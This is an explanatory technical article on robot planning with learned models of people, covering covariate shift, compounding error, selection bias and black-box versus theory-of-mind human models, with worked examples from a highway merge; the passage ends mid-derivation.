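# Covariate Shift and Compounding Error When Robots Plan with Learned Models of People

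## How a robot plans with a learned model of a person

A robot that shares a road or a room with people has to choose its actions before it knows what the people will do. A common design has two components. A *human model*, which engineers either write by hand or fit to recordings of people, predicts what a person will do in a given situation. A *planner* then searches for the robot actions with the best predicted outcome. This works as long as the predictions are accurate for the actions the planner picks. But the search can find robot behaviour that appears nowhere in the recordings, and the human model's predictions of how people will respond to it may be badly wrong.

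A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a human driver is coming up from behind in the left lane. The robot car can move left ahead of the human, or let the human pass and merge behind. Merging ahead saves time if the human slows down, but may end in a crash otherwise. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) describes a driving experiment built around this scene. Its notation, slightly simplified, fits most planners that use a learned model of a person.

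### The planning loop

The robot car repeats one cycle, typically several times a second.

1. It measures the state $s$: the position, speed and heading of both cars, usually together with their recent motion.
2. The planner proposes a robot plan $u_R$, a sequence of accelerations and turns over a fixed number of time steps. That number is the *horizon*.
3. The human model $f$ predicts the human plan $u_H = f(s, u_R)$, the actions the driver will take over the same steps.
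4. A reward function $R_R$ scores the two plans together. It credits progress along the road and subtracts penalties for collisions, for straying over lane edges and for running into the trucks.
5. After scoring many candidate plans, the robot car executes only the first action of the best one.
6. It observes what the human driver actually did, and the cycle starts again.

In one line, the chosen plan is

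$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R, f(s, u_R)\big).$$

The robot's plan appears twice on the right-hand side, once because the robot's own motion earns reward and once inside $f$, because what the robot does changes what the person does. The real driver's behavior does not appear, so a plan can score highest either because it is good or because errors in $f$ make it look better than it is. *Model exploitation* is the planner's tendency to pick plans that look good only because the human model is wrong about them.

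Suppose a successful merge ahead of the driver is worth 10, a crash −100, and waiting 2. If $f$ predicts a 95% chance that the driver yields, merging ahead has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is better than waiting. If the true chance is 80%, the expected value is 8 − 20 = −12. The break-even chance is about 93%, so an error of a few percentage points can reverse the decision.

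Real planners show the effect as well. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that predicts how traffic will respond to each of five rough manoeuvres, then fine-tunes each manoeuvre without updating its prediction. A penalty keeps the fine-tuned plan close to the original manoeuvre. When they removed the penalty, the simulated car's progress score on a set of hard scenarios rose by 4.0 points, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3, because the search had moved to plans for which the old prediction was no longer reliable.

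Planners differ mostly in how they search. Swamy and colleagues improve a single plan step by step, using the gradient of the reward. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) randomly perturb the previous plan, score the variants and average them, giving more weight to the better-scoring ones. ("Ego" is the field's word for the robot's own car.) In *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017) presented an earlier planner for two cars that had to swap lanes before a highway cutoff. It simulated nearly 100,000 human futures every 0.3 seconds, but looked only 1.5 seconds ahead, in 15 steps. Schmerling and colleagues argued that interactive predictions over long horizons are hard to trust in any case.

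Replanning gives some protection. If the human driver fails to slow down, the robot car can detect this at the next observation and abort while there is still room. But the observation corrects the robot's estimate of the state without changing $f$. A model that overestimates how much the driver will yield may repeat that error at every step until the gap has closed.

Robots that navigate crowds use the same loop as cars, with many pedestrians in place of one driver. In a handover experiment from *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a neural network forecast the position of an operator's hand one second ahead, and the robot arm adjusted its path to keep clear. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026), Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues ran the loop on mobile robots that drove between workstations while pairs of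 people assembled block towers in the same cramped space. They name warehouses, hospitals, factories and the home as settings for such robots.

### Predictions with and without the robot's plan

Step 3 involves a choice about whether the human forecast depends on the robot's plan. Many human models take only the state as input, so that $u_H = f(s)$, and return the same forecast whatever the robot is about to do. The simplest assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity. In the merge scene, such a model predicts that the human driver will arrive at full speed under every candidate plan. When the gap is tight, the robot car therefore predicts a crash if it merges ahead, so it waits.

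In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) called the driving that results from this approach "defensive and opaque". In their version of the merge, a robot car that treated the human as a moving obstacle merged behind, while one that anticipated the human's braking merged ahead. In dense traffic, the defensive car can find no acceptable move and stand still, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that a more accurate forecast does not solve this, because the forecast still would not depend on the robot's plan.

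A model that takes the robot's plan as input can make the opposite error and predict too much yielding. Mustafa and colleagues compared planners with and without such models in simulated traffic. When merging into an adjacent lane, a planner with a plan-independent forecast completed 37.5% of its merges, while planners with plan-dependent forecasts completed 56% to 75%. On a highway on-ramp, three simpler plan-dependent planners collided in 15% to 25% of runs because their forecasts overestimated how readily the approaching car would give way. The plan-independent planner collided in 10% of runs, and the full method, which weighs several possible responses to each plan, had no collisions. Each planner had only 20 on-ramp runs, so the difference between 10% and 25% is three collisions, which is weak evidence for ranking the planners.

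A forecast that depends on the robot's plan adds little where the robot has little influence on anyone. When Distelzweig and colleagues replaced their plan-dependent forecast with a plan-independent one, the overall score rose by only 0.14 points on the hard scenarios but fell by 4.36 on 30 lane-change scenarios, mostly because of lost progress.

### Black-box and theory-of-mind models

A *black-box model* is a human model, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to behaviour without assumptions about why people act. Swamy and colleagues used a small network, with three layers of 128 units, that takes in the recent history of both cars, their current states and the robot plan, and outputs a human plan. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to what the driver did in the recordings. Schmerling and colleagues trained theirs on 1,105 lane swaps between pairs of human drivers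 in a simulator. Their network outputs a probability distribution, because the same driver might speed up to pass first or brake to pass second. More recent networks generate traffic piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. To query such a network about a candidate plan, Distelzweig and colleagues overwrite the robot car's generated motion with the plan after every half-second step, and the network continues the other cars' motion from there. The output estimates how traffic continues after a car has moved that way, but in the training data that car was following another driver's decisions, not the planner's.

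A *theory-of-mind model* treats the person as an agent with goals or beliefs and predicts actions from them. In Swamy and colleagues' version, the human driver also maximises a reward, $r_H = \theta^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of features, such as closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges and forward progress, and $\theta$ holds the weight the driver gives to each. Engineers choose the features and learn the weights by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for weights under which the recorded actions are good choices. The model then predicts the human plan with the highest total reward given $u_R$, so the robot's planner contains a second planner for the person. That second planner needs an account of what the driver believes about the robot, which is itself reasoning about the driver. Swamy and colleagues stop this regress by assuming that the driver knows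 the robot's plan, which they concede is a very strong assumption.

Other models relax the assumption that the person acts optimally, or change the person's objective. *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction* (Dragan) uses a "noisy-rational" person, who takes action $u_H$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s, u_H; \theta)}$, where $Q$ is the action's value to that person and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. *Planning Human-Robot Co-manipulation* (Haninger and Peternel, 2024) models a person handling objects together with a robot, and takes the person's objective from research on motor control, where speed trades off against accuracy. All such models can be *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces what people do. For example, there may be no $\theta$ that fits a driver who panics and stops abruptly.

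### Names for what goes wrong

*Covariate shift* means that the situations a model is used in are distributed differently from those in its training data, while the true responses to a given situation stay the same. Suppose the recordings contain mostly gentle merges with long gaps, and the planner proposes to cut in sharply. Human drivers still respond to a sharp merge as they would have when the recordings were made, but the model has seen too few sharp merges. The problem is worse in planning than in ordinary prediction. *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases* (2022) notes that a planner exploring its options is likely to query the model about novel states.

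An *interaction-driven shift* is a change in people's behaviour caused by a change in the robot's behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. If the car starts to accelerate aggressively, pedestrians make different decisions about crossing, and recordings made around the slow car no longer describe their behaviour. A new plan based on new recordings changes pedestrians' behaviour again, which the paper calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Handovers have a similar problem. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) reports that people in a user study helped the robot when they anticipated a failure, so a more reliable robot would presumably get less help.

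Whether interaction-driven shift is also covariate shift depends on what $f$ takes as input. Suppose the robot car starts to cut in more sharply and human drivers brake harder as a result. If $f$ takes the robot's plan as input, drivers may still respond to any given plan as they did before. In that case, the shift is covariate shift, because sharp plans are rare in the training data. If $f$ does not take the plan as input, the same input is now paired with a different response, and adding more recordings from before the change will not help.

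People may also differ from those in the recordings for reasons unrelated to the robot's plan. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) studies crowds in which some pedestrians make way for a robot and others do not. It treats a change in that mix as distinct from the covariate shift that the robot's policy causes.

*Compounding error* is the growth of prediction error over time because each wrong prediction leads to a situation where the next one is worse. If $f$ predicts slightly too much braking in the first half-second, it places the human car slightly too far back. The next prediction starts from that position, where the wider gap makes yielding look even easier. By the end of the horizon, the model may predict a comfortable gap that no real driver would have left. Theorists have bounded how fast such errors can grow.

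Whether a test reveals any of this depends on its design. *Open-loop testing* scores predictions against fixed recordings. For example, the tester gives $f$ the start of a recorded merge and compares its forecast with what the driver then did. *Closed-loop testing* scores the system while its own actions affect what happens next, which requires responses from either a real person or a *simulated person*, a human model used in a real person's place. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores a driving system in situations an expert got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations it got itself into. *DriveE2E* (2025) is a hybrid: it lets the robot car steer freely and generates sensor views to match, but replays the recorded motion of all other traffic. Because the other vehicles don't react to the robot car, the test can't show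 how a human driver would respond to it merging ahead of them.

### Copying an expert and modelling a partner

Much of the robotics literature on covariate shift concerns a different problem, in which a robot copies an expert. In *behaviour cloning*, engineers use ordinary supervised learning to train a model to copy the expert's recorded actions, and the robot then takes the actions the model predicts. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes the usual failure, in which small errors carry the robot to states that the demonstrations hardly cover, the model becomes less reliable there, and the deviations accumulate.

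In the merge scene, the robot car plans its own actions using a model that imitates the driver in the left lane. This model is often trained by the same supervised learning as in behavioural cloning, but the planner chooses the situations in which to query it. A cloned policy drifts into unfamiliar states through its own mistakes, whereas a planner's search moves directly towards them whenever $f$ predicts a favourable response there.

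Departing from the recordings is also usually a fault in a cloned policy, but it can be the whole benefit of using a planner. The planner in Sadigh and colleagues' robot car generated a plan to back up slightly at an intersection so that a human driver would go first, a signal that nobody had programmed. Their user study suggested that the robot could bring about such responses in people. So a plan's novelty does not show that the prediction behind it is wrong, and a rule against novel plans would exclude some good ones.

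The remedies also differ. A well-known fix for cloning lets the robot act, then asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached. The expert can answer without having to act in those states. A human model needs data on how a person responds to the robot, and *off-policy data*, recorded with some other agent in the robot's place, may not contain those responses. *On-policy data*, recorded while the robot runs its current planner, contains them only for the plans the planner tries. Learning how drivers respond to a sharp merge requires someone to merge sharply in front of a real driver, or in front of a simulated one whose responses come from another human model.

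## Why prediction errors grow once the robot acts on them

A model of people can predict recorded behaviour almost perfectly and still lead a planner to make bad decisions. The planner creates situations that are rare in the recordings (mismatch), early errors make later predictions worse (compounding), and the search favours plans that the model overrates (selection). These causes usually occur together, but each can lead to bad decisions alone. Mismatch can affect a robot that looks only one step ahead, where there is no compounding, or a robot with only one available plan, where there is no selection.

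### Mismatch

Engineers usually report a model's error as an average over recorded situations, but the average that matters is over the situations the robot's own plan brings about. Those situations depend on which plan the robot's search finds, so engineers don't know them when they train the model.

Suppose one recorded situation in 1,000 is a sharp merge, and the model predicts the other driver wrongly in half of the sharp merges and correctly in every other situation. Its average error on the recordings is 0.0005, or one mistake in 2,000. If the planner then starts merging sharply in one situation out of five, the average error becomes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. That is 200 times the error on the recordings, although neither the model nor the drivers have changed.

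The general rule has the same form. Let $x$ stand for a situation together with the robot's action in it, $\nu(x)$ for its share of the recordings and $d(x)$ for its share of what the robot meets when it follows its plan. Then

$$\sum_x d(x)\,\mathrm{err}(x) \;\le\; c \sum_x \nu(x)\,\mathrm{err}(x), \qquad c = \max_x \frac{d(x)}{\nu(x)}.$$

In the example, $c$ = 0.2 / 0.001 = 200. If the recordings contain no sharp merges at all, $c$ is infinite, and a low error on the recordings gives no guarantee about the error once the robot acts on the predictions.

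This ratio comes from *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012), which studies controllers optimised against a learned model. Ross and Bagnell tested the problem on a simulated helicopter, with data from three sources: noisy points along the desired path, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added to its commands. They fitted a model once and then optimised a controller against it. In each of two versions of the task, the helicopter hovered well with only one of the three sources. A helicopter is easier to model than a driver, because its physics doesn't depend on who is flying it.

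More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and Bagnell split the model's error into a part that comes from having too little data, which shrinks as the data grow, and a part that remains because no model in the class matches the real system. The mismatch ratio multiplies both parts. Human models are misspecified, so the second part never reaches zero, and a model fitted mostly to gentle merges will tend to predict those more accurately than other merges.

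*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version of the bound, with a sum in place of Ross and Bagnell's product. It bounds the error in a plan's predicted value by adding a term for the model's error on its data to a term for how differently the robot acts from whoever collected the data. A robot can keep the second term small by driving as the recorded drivers did, but then it gives up much of the benefit of planning.

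### Compounding

If we take the mismatch as given and measure the error where the robot actually goes, we still need to know how much a small error at each step can distort the predicted value of a whole plan.

The robot acts for $T$ steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, so it lies between 0 and $T$. $J(u)$ is the expected return when the robot follows plan $u$ among real people, and $J_{\text{model}}(u)$ is the return the model predicts. We measure the error of one step by the *total variation distance* between the predicted and real distributions of the next situation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the distance is 0.01, the predicted and real probabilities of any event at the next step, such as the driver braking, differ by at most one percentage point. We assume that at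 every time step this distance, averaged over the situations the robot really reaches at that step, is at most $e$.

The bound follows from replacing the model with reality one step at a time. There are $T-1$ transitions between the $T$ steps. Let $J_k$ be the expected return if the first $k$ transitions are real and the model supplies the rest. Then $J_0$ is the model's prediction and $J_{T-1}$ is the real return. $J_k$ and $J_{k-1}$ differ only in transition $k$, after which $T-k$ steps remain, worth between 0 and $T-k$ in total. Shifting probability by at most $e$ changes the average of such a quantity by at most $e(T-k)$. Adding up all the replacements gives

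$$\big|J(u) - J_{\text{model}}(u)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} e\,(T-k) \;=\; e\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

The growth is quadratic because a longer horizon has more steps at which the model can err and more later steps that each error can affect. In a 50-step plan, an error in the first transition can distort all 49 later rewards, while an error in the last can distort only one.

With $T$ = 50, which is five seconds at ten steps a second, an error of $e$ = 0.01 gives a bound of 12.25 out of a possible 50. A model with $e$ = 0.04 is 96% right at each step and looks good in a one-step test, but its bound is 49. That bound is almost useless, since two returns between 0 and 50 can't differ by more than 50.

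Shortening the horizon lowers the bound more than proportionally. As a share of the maximum return, the bound is $e(T-1)/2$. At $e$ = 0.04, this is 98% for 50 steps but 28% for the 15 steps used by Schmerling and colleagues' lane-swapping planner. However, a robot that plans only 1.5 seconds ahead may miss the benefit of a merge that takes four seconds.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of result the *simulation lemma*. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) showed that the usual version overstates the damage, because it counts the same probability as going wrong more than once. They track the overlap between the model's distribution and the real one. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-e$ of it, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-e)^t$, and the gap in return is at most

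$$T - \frac{1-(1-e)^T}{e}.$$

For 50 steps this gives 10.5 at $e$ = 0.01 and 28.2 at $e$ = 0.04. The improvement requires the error to be at most $e$ in every situation, not just on average. This is much harder to establish for a model of a person, because the limit must also hold in situations nobody has recorded.

Even the smaller figure would be a serious failure, and it can happen. Suppose a model predicts that a driver will yield for all 50 steps, and the robot earns 1 for each step the driver yields. At each step, there is a 4% chance that the real driver stops yielding, after which the robot earns nothing. The model is off by only 0.04 per step, but it predicts a return of 50 when the real expected return is about 21.8.

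Replanning limits compounding error but does not remove it. In each planning cycle, the robot still chooses its first action by comparing predicted returns over the whole horizon, and those returns include the compounded error.

### Selection

Picking the highest-scoring plan can mislead a planner even when the model has no bias. Suppose the planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any plan chosen in advance, the score is right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and because the plans are equally good, that is the one with the largest positive error.

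The probability that all 100 errors fall below a value $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{100}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that any single error does. The probability for all 100 reaches one half at $x$ = 2.46, and the largest error averages about 2.5. So the robot overrates its chosen plan by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The overrating grows slowly with the number of plans compared, from 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans to 3.2 with 1,000.

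In this example the overrating does no harm, because all the plans are equally good. If one of the 100 plans were truly better than the rest by two standard deviations, the planner would pick it only about a third of the time. Otherwise it would pick an ordinary plan whose error happened to be more favorable, and lose the whole advantage.

In practice, the errors in different plans' scores aren't independent. A hundred slight variations on one merge share most of their error, so they may behave like a handful of plans with independent errors. An error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't change the ranking.

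The size of the errors also varies from plan to plan, which makes selection worse. Suppose 50 of the 100 equal plans resemble the recordings and have errors with standard deviation 1, while the other 50 are unfamiliar and have errors with standard deviation 3. The chosen plan almost always comes from the unfamiliar group, and the model overrates it by nearly 7 on average. Selection therefore favours the situations where mismatch is greatest. Ross and Bagnell describe the same effect, in which a model can badly underestimate the cost of going where data are scarce, and the optimised controller then goes there. For this reason, they thought the worst case of their mismatch ratio was "likely to be realized in practice".

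### How much the robot loses

An overrated plan may still be the best one available. To see what errors cost the robot, compare the plan it chose with the plan that would really have been best. Adding and subtracting the model's predictions for both gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\text{best}) - J(\text{chosen}) ={}& \big[J(\text{best}) - J_{\text{model}}(\text{best})\big] + \big[J_{\text{model}}(\text{best}) - J_{\text{model}}(\text{chosen})\big] \\
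&+ \big[J_{\text{model}}(\text{chosen}) - J(\text{chosen})\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The planner chose the plan with the highest predicted return, so the middle bracket is zero or negative. Dropping it leaves the regret bound:

$$J(\text{best}) - J(\text{chosen}) \;\le\; \big[J(\text{best}) - J_{\text{model}}(\text{best})\big] + \big[J_{\text{model}}(\text{chosen}) - J(\text{chosen})\big].$$

If the search stops short of the model's optimum, the shortfall must be added back. The first bracket is how much the model underrates the best plan, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. The compounding bound limits each bracket if $e$ describes the model's error along the plan in that bracket.

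The merge from the previous section shows both. The model overestimated the chance that the driver would yield, so the robot merged and did 14 worse than if it had waited. If the error is reversed, so that drivers yield 99% of the time but the model predicts 80%, the robot waits. Merging is then worth 8.9 and waiting 2, so the robot does 6.9 worse than if it had merged.

A robot that merges too boldly will soon record drivers who fail to yield, so its own data can reveal the mistake. If it always waits instead, it records nothing about how drivers respond to a merge and can go on underestimating how well merging would work indefinitely.

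A model must therefore be accurate both where the planner goes and where the best plan would go. This lesson comes from Ross and Bagnell, whose bound on the robot's loss grows with the average of two mismatch ratios, one for the chosen policy and one for the policy it is compared with. They showed that the first ratio disappears if engineers keep retraining the model on data from the robot's current behaviour, a procedure based on DAgger. The second is unavoidable, because no method can match a policy that spends most of its time where the data are thin. Keeping it small requires deliberately gathering data from near good plans.

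Swamy and colleagues saw this in their simulated merge. Neither off-policy data nor repeated rounds of on-policy data seemed to improve their black-box model's driving, but adding data from a robot already following the optimal plan did. They could generate this missing data only because they had programmed the simulated driver themselves, so the result doesn't show how to get it otherwise.

Both brackets concern returns rather than individual predictions, and a model can be wrong about a person without causing the planner to choose a bad plan. In an earlier version of the same work, the robot car tried to get a driver ahead of it to leave the lane. Most wrong predictions also had the driver moving aside, so the robot still found the right plan. Swamy and colleagues redesigned the task because the earlier version couldn't distinguish good models from bad ones.

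### When growth is faster or slower than quadratic

The rate of growth depends mainly on what happens to a small deviation after it occurs. Suppose each prediction adds a fresh error of 1 cm to the gap between two cars, and each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor $g$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = g\,\delta_t + 1\text{ cm}.$$

If $g = 0.9$, deviations shrink and the total levels off at about 10 cm. If $g = 1$, deviations persist and the total reaches 50 cm after 50 steps and 1 metre after 100. If $g = 1.05$, the total is about 2 metres after 50 steps and 26 metres after 100. When the penalty at each step is proportional to the deviation, the summed penalty grows with the horizon linearly for $g = 0.9$, quadratically for $g = 1$ and exponentially for $g = 1.05$.

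Most of the theory behind these rates is about robots that copy an expert. It is also relevant to planning, because a black-box human model copies human behavior, and the planner runs that model forward to make its predictions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical result that a policy that makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps once it is in control. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as the next input. The model errs 1% of the time when given the correct input, which would average 0.5 mistakes in 50 predictions, but it averages about 9.4 when it uses its own outputs.

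Ross and colleagues also show when growth is only linear. Let $\epsilon$ be the error in the situations the learner itself reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small whatever the horizon, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The compounding bound above can be tightened in the same way. If no single wrong transition can change the remaining return by more than $u$, each term $e(T-k)$ shrinks to at most $eu$.

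In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behaviour cloning often avoids the quadratic growth in error that researchers had long considered normal. They assume a deterministic expert, a model class that contains that expert, and a model that shares its parameters across time steps, as most neural networks do. They train the model with the *log loss*, which penalises it more when it gives less probability to the recorded action.

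Their analysis is based on whole runs instead of single steps. It uses the probability that the copy and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Until the first disagreement they follow the same path, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, and the mismatch between the expert's situations and the copy's does not affect it. A run with a disagreement loses at most the whole return $R$, so the expected loss is at most $R$ times that probability. Training with log loss on $n$ recorded runs makes the probability fall roughly as $1/n$, with no extra factor for the horizon. This bound on the loss therefore grows linearly with the horizon if every step can earn up to 1, and does not grow if the total return is capped. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards normalised to cap the total return, longer horizons did not increase the loss.

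*Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that quadratic growth is still unavoidable in the worst case for tabular imitation, where the learner stores a separate entry for each state. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result, which recovers the quadratic rate when a model learns separate parameters for each time step.

People don't meet the conditions for the favourable result because they aren't deterministic. The same driver may brake one day and speed up the next. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert acts randomly, the loss can fall as slowly as $T/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the horizon.

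No practical model class contains an exact model of human behavior. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when a class is misspecified in this way, log-loss training can produce a model whose error grows with the horizon, even though the class contains a much better one. Changing the loss doesn't solve this, because any training objective that sums separate losses for each step can produce a model whose error exceeds that of the best model in the class by a factor that grows at least linearly with the horizon. Methods that avoid this growth exist in principle, but they are too slow to be practical.

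One of their examples of misspecification is a model given only the current observation to copy an expert whose actions also depend on the past. Human demonstrators' actions depend on the past in this way. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. They predicted a person's action most accurately from what the robot had observed ten steps earlier, and less accurately from its current observation. If people responded only to the present, older observations could not have been more informative. A model of a person therefore needs recent history in its input to avoid being misspecified from the start.

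The quadratic bounds measure error by whether two actions differ, or by total variation, and both measures are too strict for continuous actions such as steering and acceleration. If a driver brakes at 2.1 m/s² and the model predicts 2.0 with certainty, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, so the bound guarantees nothing even though the prediction is close. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured error by distance instead. They constructed tasks in which a copy's error in use over $T$ steps is at least about $1.05^T$ times its training error, up to a ceiling. That factor is 11 for 50 steps and 131 for 100.

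In the tasks Simchowitz and colleagues study, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the physical system is stable, so disturbances die out by themselves. But the learner doesn't know exactly which system it is controlling, because there are two, each with its own expert, and it can't fully tell them apart using the recordings. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system and destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates the recordings well must amplify errors in one of the two. In their simulation, a controller that did nothing made larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

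The result applies to simple policies, meaning smooth ones that look only at the current state and whose randomness is the same everywhere. Designers can avoid it with training data that are well spread around the expert's path, knowledge of the system's dynamics, or more complex policies. One such policy uses *action chunking*, in which the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before predicting again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that roboticists often justify chunking by saying that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Lazzati and colleagues found that this explains little of the benefit. On the same 90 tasks, a policy that chose every action separately, but from an older observation, did as well as chunking or better. This matters for robots near people, because a robot doesn't react to anyone while it is carrying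 out a chunk.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced small action errors in individual states and tracked how they spread in robots trained by imitation. States where errors clearly died out were uncommon, and amplification was common among the states with a clear result. Growth was fastest at first and then levelled off, so no single value of $g$ describes a whole task. These results support neither the most optimistic theory nor unlimited exponential growth.

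### Partners who correct errors and partners who amplify them

The compounding and regret bounds hold for any partner, cooperative or not, as long as $e$ measures the error in situations the robot reaches with that partner. But the faster and slower rates depend on what the partner does after an error, so applying the results about copying an expert to them requires care.

In the linear bound of Ross and colleagues, an expert takes over the controls after each mistake. When the robot car merges into too small a gap, nobody takes over, so recovery depends on the robot's replanning and on the other driver. If the other driver brakes, an ordinary gap returns within a second or two, so the mistake does little harm and $u$ is small. A driver who speeds up to defend the gap makes the same mistake much more harmful, and one who panics and stops may create a situation that no recording covers.

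Two cautious partners can also amplify an error between them. A robot and a pedestrian who meet in a corridor may both step to the same side, then both step back. Each correction would work if the other stood still. This resembles the pairs of systems that Simchowitz and colleagues built, in which a correction suited to one system destabilises the other. Knowing the dynamics is one way to avoid their result, but a robot planner knows only part of them. Engineers can measure how a car responds to its brakes, while they are still trying to learn how a person responds to the car.

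When people correct a robot's errors, the robot's reward may not account for their effort. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) studies household robots that decide for themselves what needs doing. Its measure of success includes the person's effort, so a wrong action counts against the robot if someone has to undo it. The paper tests earlier methods with a simulated user, driven by a language model, who adapts to what the robot does. Methods that had performed well against fixed recordings did far worse, and some created more work than they saved. If the reward had ignored the person's effort, many of their errors would have counted as harmless because someone had corrected them. The simulated user is also a model of a person, so the drop in performance may be larger or smaller in real homes.

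The bounds also assume that people respond to the robot in one fixed way, but people adapt. If drivers learn over several weeks that a certain kind of robot car always gives way, they may stop yielding to it. A value of $e$ measured in the first week then no longer limits the error in the tenth, even if the robot's plans and the situations it meets look much the same.

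## Choosing between a black-box model and a theory of mind

A planner needs to predict how people will respond to robot plans that nobody has recorded. A black-box model extends patterns in its training data, while a theory-of-mind model assumes that people pursue the same goals in new situations as in old ones. Swamy and colleagues compared the two directly in two versions of the same paper and reached a different conclusion in each.

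### How each model predicts a response

The black-box model is a single function,

$$u_H = f(h_R, h_H, s, u_R),$$

where $h_R$ and $h_H$ are the recent histories of the robot car and the human car. Recordings contain actions, not plans, so during training $u_R$ is whatever the other car did next. The network has about 33,000 adjustable weights between its hidden layers alone, and none of them has a meaning that engineers fixed in advance.

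The theory-of-mind model has five weights, one for each feature of the driver's reward: closeness to the other car, closeness to lane edges, forward progress, harsh control and leaving the road. The predicted plan is the one that maximises $\theta^\top \Phi(s, u_H, u_R)$, where $\Phi$ adds up each feature over the whole plan. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, analyse a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, which picks the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. If a noisily rational driver chooses a plan with probability proportional to $e^{\theta^\top \Phi}$, the gradient of the log-probability is

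$$\Phi(\text{recorded plan}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\Phi].$$

If the recorded driver stayed farther from other cars than the model predicts, training increases the penalty for being close to them. Training stops when the recorded and predicted feature totals match on average.

A small example shows how differently the two models extrapolate. Suppose the robot plans to merge $g$ metres ahead of a driver who prefers a gap of 10 metres, and the driver can widen the gap by $b$ metres by braking. The driver's reward is $-b^2 - w(10-g-b)^2$, where the first term is the effort of braking and $w$ is the weight on closeness. Setting the derivative to zero gives

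$$b = \frac{w}{1+w}\,(10-g).$$

If a recording shows a driver adding 1 metre to an 8-metre gap, then $w$ = 1, and the theory-of-mind model predicts that the driver will add 4 metres to a 2-metre gap, even though its data include no gap that small. A network trained only on gaps of 7 to 9 metres could output almost anything at 2 metres. But the theory-of-mind prediction is right only if drivers make the same trade-off at close range. If they never add more than 2 metres, the model overestimates the added distance by at least a factor of two, which is dangerous because the robot expects more room than it will get.

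Swamy and colleagues' planner improves its plan by following a gradient, so it also needs to know how the driver's response changes as the plan changes:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \left(\frac{\partial u_H}{\partial u_R}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}.$$

They first trained both models on recordings of a driver alone on the road. The driver had nobody to react to, so the driver's actions did not depend on $u_R$, and the network's derivative $\partial u_H/\partial u_R$ ended up close to zero. The planner therefore does not predict that moving left will make the driver slow down, so it waits.

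For the theory-of-mind model, the derivative follows from the driver's own optimum, where $\partial R_H/\partial u_H = 0$. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H}{\partial u_R} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}.$$

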